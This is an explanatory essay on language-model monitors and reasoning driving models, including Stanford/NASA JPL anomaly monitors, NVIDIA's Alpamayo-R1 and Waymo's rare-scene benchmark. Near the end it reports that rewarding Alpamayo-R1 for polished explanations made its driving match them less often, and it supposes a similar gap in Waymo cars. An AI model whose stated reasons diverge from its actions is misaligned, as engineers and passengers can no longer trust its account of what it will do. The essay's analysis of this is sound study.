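A car could divide the work similarly, with its usual software steering and braking while a language model checks the scene for anything likely to mislead that software. Researchers at Stanford and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built such a monitor in 2023 and tested it on simulated versions of the stop-sign billboard and the truck carrying traffic lights.

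This tests the argument about bodies more directly than word ratings or physics questions do. The monitor relied on a language model that had learned from text and had never driven. If the model could supply the knowledge that the Teslas' software lacked, at least this part of common sense doesn't require a body. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the cause could be a bad description of the scene or a badly chosen question rather than missing knowledge.

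### A monitor that reads a list of objects

Elhafsi and colleagues used CARLA, a simulator that draws towns, country roads and motorways for testing driving software. They built 69 cases by hand.

| Type of case | Number | What the car meets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop signs | 10 | Stop signs at junctions |
| Ordinary traffic lights | 10 | Working lights |
| Pictured stop signs | 16 | A billboard or poster that shows a stop sign |
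| Carried traffic lights | 18 | A truck transporting a traffic light |
| Strange objects | 15 | A plane, boat, elephant, robot or train in the next lane |

The simulated car obeyed any stop sign or traffic light that its software detected. The researchers report that all the odd cases made it stop somewhere unsafe, such as the middle of a junction or a motorway.

Twice a second, the monitor took the picture from the car's camera and went through these steps:

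1. An object detector called OWL-ViT compared the picture with phrases the researchers had prepared. These paired objects with places, such as "near the road".
2. The monitor put the phrases that matched into a written prompt.
3. The language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, answered four questions about each object. Is it common to see while driving? Can it influence the car? Can the car drive safely near it? Could it cause an unpredictable or unsafe manoeuvre?
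4. The model then classified each object, and finally the whole scene, as normal or anomalous.

The prompt included an example in which a cyclist on the pavement and a car on the road were normal, but a pedestrian with a bright green balloon was an anomaly because the self-driving car might mistake the balloon for a green light. The language model never received the picture, so it had only the list of phrases, this example and its training to judge the scene.

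### Detection and false alarms

The researchers compared the language model with the Mahalanobis distance from ordinary driving pictures and with SCOD, a measure of the object detector's uncertainty.

| Method | Pictured stop signs caught, % | Carried lights caught, % | Strange objects caught, % | All caught, % | False alarms on ordinary routes, % of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 94 | 84 | 100 | 92 | 32 |
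| SCOD | 13 | 63 | 7 | 30 | 5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31 | 47 | 67 | 48 | 5 |

(The paper prints 37 per cent for the language model's false alarms, but its separate figures for stop signs and traffic lights give 32.)

The comparison somewhat favours the language model. The researchers set the other two methods to raise false alarms in only 5 per cent of checks on ordinary routes, and a looser setting would have let them catch more. SCOD's best result, on the carried lights, also owed little to understanding the scene. The truck in the simulator was a Tesla Cybertruck, which the car's software often failed to detect.

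The scoring was generous too. An anomaly counted as caught if the monitor raised an alarm at any check while it was in view. On the routes with anomalies, the language model raised false alarms in 12 per cent of checks when there was nothing odd to see. A monitor that raised alarms at random at that rate would catch an anomaly that stayed in view for five seconds, or ten checks, with a probability of

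1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 72 per cent.

However, luck probably explains only a little of the result. On the same routes, the Mahalanobis distance raised false alarms in 37 per cent of checks and still caught fewer than half of the anomalies.

The false alarms are a bigger problem, because a car that slowed down for each one would be impractical. On ordinary routes with traffic lights, the language model raised a false alarm in 46 per cent of checks, or almost one a second.

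Elhafsi and colleagues traced most of the mistakes to OWL-ViT, which had learned from real photographs and often misread the simulator's images. It described one real stop sign as an image on a billboard, perhaps because the lighting made the background look flat. When the researchers replaced its descriptions with correct ones from the simulator, the language model caught all 50 anomalies, and its false alarms on ordinary routes fell to 10 per cent of checks, which would still mean one every five seconds. The result is good evidence that a text-only model can have the knowledge needed to judge these scenes, provided that it gets an accurate description of them from another source.

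### Mistakes in the model's reasoning

The language model itself made some mistakes. It once flagged a roadside building because the building might block the car's view, although it had accepted similar buildings elsewhere. In another scene it accepted a stop sign on a billboard as normal because the car "should be able to recognize and obey stop signs". Listing the objects in a different order reversed both judgments. The order wouldn't matter to a person who understands billboards. The model had the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it reliably.

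Its explanations also followed the worked example closely. Without an example, the model produced more original answers, but they were less relevant to driving.

The model also misinterpreted ordinary language, treating a "house on the sidewalk" as an anomaly because it took the phrase to mean a house standing on the pavement. The image would have made the meaning clear, and the researchers recommended giving future models images as well as text.

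The researchers also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm that puts coloured blocks into bowls. In 250 trials, they added an object that resembled a block or a bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head. The language model warned about 86 per cent of these objects, which is close to human judgment. But its warnings didn't predict what the arm would do.

| What the arm did | Trials | Trials with a warning | Share |
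|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 136 | 113 | 83% |
| Succeeded | 114 | 103 | 90% |

The model warned slightly more often before successes than before failures. The arm often failed for no obvious reason, even without distractions. For example, it reached repeatedly for an empty part of the table. Knowing what purple spatulas look like doesn't help predict such failures. A monitor needs knowledge of the particular machine's weaknesses as well as common sense about the scene.

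### Waiting for an answer at 15 metres per second

A correct warning can also come too late. A car moving at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour) travels 30 metres during a two-second wait for the warning, about twice its stopping distance under hard braking.

In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) measured the delays using a small onboard computer and accessed the two GPT models over the internet.

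| Task | Average time, seconds | Distance at 15 m/s, metres |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the objects and comparing them with past drives (OWL-ViT and MPNet) | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Comparing with a larger model (Mistral), after the objects are listed | 0.32 | 5 |
| Written reasoning by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.1 | 47 |
| Written reasoning by GPT-4 | 18.9 | 283 |

Their solution was to combine a fast detector with a slow reasoner. The fast detector uses a language model to turn a description of the scene into a list of numbers, e, and compares it with stored lists, eᵢ, from ordinary trips. In its simplest form, the anomaly score is

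s = −max cos(e, eᵢ),

where the cosine measures how similar two lists are. The score is low if the robot has met something similar before. The detector raises an alarm when the score is higher than 95 per cent of the scores for ordinary scenes.

Describing a scene in words makes a semantic anomaly easier to find. A traffic light on a truck may hardly change the picture of a street, but the phrase "traffic light on a truck" has a very different meaning from "traffic light at a junction". A model trained on text can represent the two phrases with noticeably different numbers, without writing out any reasoning.

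The slow reasoner then decides whether the odd thing is dangerous. This step matters because odd scenes are so rare. Suppose that they make up 0.03 per cent of what a car meets, as in Waymo's driving logs, and that the fast detector catches 95 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of ordinary scenes. The number of false alarms for each real one is

(0.9997 × 0.05) / (0.0003 × 0.95) ≈ 175.

While the slow reasoner runs, the planner makes only moves that keep its safe alternatives available, which usually means slowing down. For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second might start slowing at 2 metres per second squared as soon as the alarm sounds. If GPT-3.5 Turbo takes 3.1 seconds to return a decision to stop, and the car then brakes hard, it travels about 42 metres after the alarm. A car that held its speed while waiting would travel about 61 metres.

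### Results on simulated roads and a real drone

Sinha and colleagues tested several detectors on driving scenes from the 2023 experiments.

| Method | Works from | Anomalies caught, % | False alarms, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, fast comparison | Text | 95 | 5 |
| MPNet, fast comparison | Text | 69 | 5 |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | Text | 74 | 19 |
| GPT-4V, written reasoning | Image | 89 | 10 |
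| CLIP, fast comparison | Image | 86 | 5 |

The fast comparison with Mistral did better than any of the GPT models, but the researchers gave Mistral and MPNet correct lists of objects from the simulator. A real car would have to make its own lists, and bad lists had caused most of the mistakes in 2023.

CLIP needed no list, but some of its stored pictures came from the same routes as the test. When the researchers stored only pictures from other routes, its false alarm rate rose to 57 per cent. It had been reacting to unfamiliar scenery as well as to unfamiliar meanings.

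The tests of the slow reasoner used written scenarios about a flying taxi. GPT-4, writing out its reasoning, was right in 90 per cent of cases about whether an odd sight called for a change of plan. Llama 2, a much smaller model, was right in 52 per cent, about what guessing would give.

The team then tested the complete system on a drone. In 500 simulated flights, the drone always reached the safe alternative that the language model had chosen. A planner that ignored the model's delay did so in 23 per cent of flights, and one that made no plan until after the warning did so in 15 per cent. These figures measure the planning, not whether the model chose well. In a demonstration with a real drone, a keyboard on the ground set off the fast detector, and the language model correctly let the drone land as planned. When another drone was already on the landing spot, the model sent the landing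 drone elsewhere.

The researchers didn't test the complete system on a car. Their drone could hover in a holding zone while it had nowhere to land, but a car on a motorway has no equally safe way to wait. The method guarantees safety only if at least one safe alternative exists when it starts.

### GPT-4o and the stop sign on a billboard

In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the simulator's images directly, with much the same four questions. GPT-4o classified a scene containing a billboard with a stop sign on it as normal. Its explanation was that the billboard "provides an important safety reminder about stopping" but doesn't directly affect the vehicle.

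This description of the billboard is correct, and it is exactly the information the Tesla's software needed. The researchers counted it as a mistake because the task was to find anything that might make the car behave unsafely, and a stop sign on a billboard had done that to a real car.

GPT-4o therefore seems to have recognised what the billboard was for. Its prompt described the car only as a "vision-based autonomous vehicle" and didn't mention that such a car might stop for any stop sign its detector found. A driving instructor would probably also say the billboard wasn't dangerous, unless they knew that their pupil braked for every red octagon. However, the prompt did contain two useful hints, the green balloon example and a question about whether each object could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. A model that reasoned well from the balloon example might have worked out that the car could also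 mistake a picture for a real sign.

Some of GPT-4o's errors came from missing or misunderstanding what was in the picture, rather than from a lack of information about the car. In one scene with a truck carrying a traffic light, it raised an alarm only because the vehicle was at an odd angle, and treated the light as an ordinary signal whose colour was unclear. In another, it described the truck as correctly parked and didn't mention the light. The researchers suggest that the artificial look of the images may have contributed to these errors.

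Overall, GPT-4o flagged 12 per cent of the frames with pictured stop signs, 30 per cent of those with carried lights and 62 per cent of those with strange objects. These rates can't be compared directly with the far higher ones of the much older text-davinci-003, because Ronecker and colleagues scored every frame separately. Under the more generous rule from 2023, even random alarms in 12 per cent of frames would catch most anomalies that stayed in view for ten frames.

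Researchers could easily test whether GPT-4o lacked knowledge or information. They could add a sentence to the prompt saying that the car stops for anything its detector labels as a stop sign, or ask whether the car has to obey the sign, which is the question a driver needs to answer. None of these studies reports either test, although Elhafsi and colleagues had already recommended telling the monitor more about the system it monitored.

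### A detector that compares patches of an image

Ronecker and colleagues also built a detector that judges scenes without using language. It uses DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million unlabeled images. DINOv2 divides a picture into 256 patches and represents each as a list of numbers, which the detector compares with the lists for patches from ordinary drives. In the better of two versions, other networks first outline each object, and the detector averages the lists for the patches inside each outline.

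This version caught 44 per cent of the anomalous frames, compared with 33 per cent for GPT-4o, but it raised false alarms in 17 per cent of normal frames, compared with 3 per cent for GPT-4o. It could also mark where the anomaly was. It caught only 17 per cent of the pictured stop signs.

The detector responds mainly to things that look new. The simpler version sometimes marked the Cybertruck, which didn't appear in the ordinary drives, but not the traffic light the truck was carrying. The detector can match GPT-4o's overall performance without any knowledge of what a traffic light is for, so a similar score doesn't imply similar understanding.

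The three monitor studies are not independent, because they use the same simulated scenes or versions of them and share several authors, including Marco Pavone. He also leads autonomous-vehicle research at the chip company NVIDIA, which has since developed driving models that reason in language.

### A driving model that writes down its reasons

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA model that drives the car itself instead of monitoring other software. It takes video from two front cameras, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, then plans a path for the next six seconds. At a junction with stop signs on every side, for example, it wrote that the car should stop and give way to a black SUV and a white pickup.

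The model began as a vision-language model with extra training on questions about the physical world. NVIDIA then trained it on driving data and on 700,000 video clips with explanations written by people and software together. The company compared it with a version trained on the same clips without the explanations. The difference is a fair estimate of what the explanations added, though both versions had also learned from a lot of driving data.

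On difficult recorded scenes, the explanations made the planned paths more accurate. The closest of six proposed paths was on average 0.87 metres from the path the car had taken, compared with 0.99 metres without explanations. NVIDIA also had both versions drive through 75 difficult 20-second scenes in a simulator.

| Result | Without explanations, % of scenes | With explanations, % of scenes |
|---|---|---|
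| Left the drivable area | 17 ± 3 | 11 ± 2 |
| Came too close to another road user | 4 ± 3 | 3 ± 2 |

The first improvement only just exceeds the stated margins of error. NVIDIA describes the second as a 25 per cent reduction, but with 75 scenes, a drop from 4 to 3 per cent means going from three scenes to about two. The other vehicles and pedestrians repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did, so the test couldn't show how the model handles people who react to it.

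Rewarding a model for better explanations can make its driving match them less often. NVIDIA gave a small version of the model further training that rewarded it for explanations that resembled reference explanations. The average grade for its explanations rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of cases in which its driving matched its explanation fell from 62 to 53 per cent. That share rose to 85 per cent only when NVIDIA also rewarded the model for driving consistently with its explanations. Before this training, the model could write that the car should stop at a sign and then move off, but produce a path on which the car never moved again.

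This limits what anyone can learn from the explanations. A correct sentence about roadworks is evidence that the model can describe them, but an engineer still has to check the path. In an NVIDIA example relevant to Waymo's closed lanes, the model first described a road with construction barriers as ordinary driving behind a red car. After further training, it wrote that the car should move right to avoid the barriers.

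*Alpamayo-R1* largely avoids the delay of the earlier monitors. Each decision takes 99 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels about 1.5 metres. Writing the explanation takes 70 of those milliseconds, even though it is only about 40 tokens long, so a longer chain of reasoning would quickly use up the time available.

All these results come from NVIDIA. The company also tested the model in a car on city streets and reports that nobody had to intervene, but it doesn't say how far the car drove. Its published example from the road is a common scene, a car waiting at a red light.

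### Waymo's test of rare scenes

Waymo has released a collection of rare scenes that outside researchers can use to test their models. Xu and colleagues at Waymo assembled 4,021 20-second clips found by searching the company's driving logs. The scenes include construction zones, animals, debris and cyclists losing control. The company also used Gemini to search for unusual objects, a task that doesn't require a fast answer.

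For each test scene, trained raters scored three possible paths from 0 to 10. They took off two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A model gets the rater's score s if its own path stays close enough to a rated one. Further away, the score falls to

s × 0.1^(d − 1),

where d is the distance from the rated path divided by the distance allowed. At normal speeds, a path may be 1 metre to the side after three seconds. One that is 1.2 metres to the side of a perfect path would score 10 × 0.1^0.2, or about 6.3, at that moment. The final score can't fall below 4.

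| Model | Reasons in language | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Yes | 7.99 |
| UniPlan | No | 7.78 |
| HMVLM | Yes | 7.74 |
| DiffusionLTF | No | 7.72 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.56 |
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.54 |

This is closer to an independent test than NVIDIA's experiments, because Waymo kept the test scores hidden from the teams that entered. Poutine, which reasons in language, came first, but another model that does so came second to last. Poutine's lead of 0.2 points is small, given that a single minor fault loses a model one point. Its developers had also used Waymo's scoring method as the reward in training, which Xu and colleagues consider a major reason for its improvement. The six models also differed in training data and design, so the table isn't enough to determine how much the reasoning itself helped.

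Each model proposed a path for a recorded scene but didn't drive it, so the test doesn't show whether a small early mistake would have led to a bigger one.

### What is in use on public roads

NVIDIA released a larger model, Alpamayo 1, in January 2026, along with more than 1,700 hours of driving data. According to IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026), developers use the model as a "teacher" to train smaller models that run in cars, rather than running it there directly. They can also use it to label recordings and evaluate driving.

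Kundu, in *Nvidia's Alpamayo AI platform for autonomous cars will debut in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA*, names that Mercedes as the first passenger car to feature Alpamayo. The two reports are compatible if the Mercedes uses a smaller model derived from Alpamayo, though neither report includes this detail. The system is only driver assistance, according to Mondo's *Stižu automobili koji mogu da razmišljaju*, a Bosnian news report, so the driver is supposed to notice if the software misreads a billboard.

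In October 2026, driving without supervision was still a goal for Mercedes. Anderson's *Mercedes Is Marching Towards Level 4 Autonomy Thanks To Nvidia* (2026) reported that the company was adopting NVIDIA's hardware to help it reach Level 4. The following month, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) still treated limited computing power and delay as constraints on reasoning models in cars.

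Waymo's robotaxis drive without supervision, and the company says their software includes a vision-language model it fine-tuned from Gemini. Waymo's recall reports don't mention the model, but if it was running in the cars that entered closed freeway lanes in 2026, it didn't prevent the mistakes. It may have recognised the closures without changing the car's path, as happened in NVIDIA's experiments when a model's explanation didn't match its driving.
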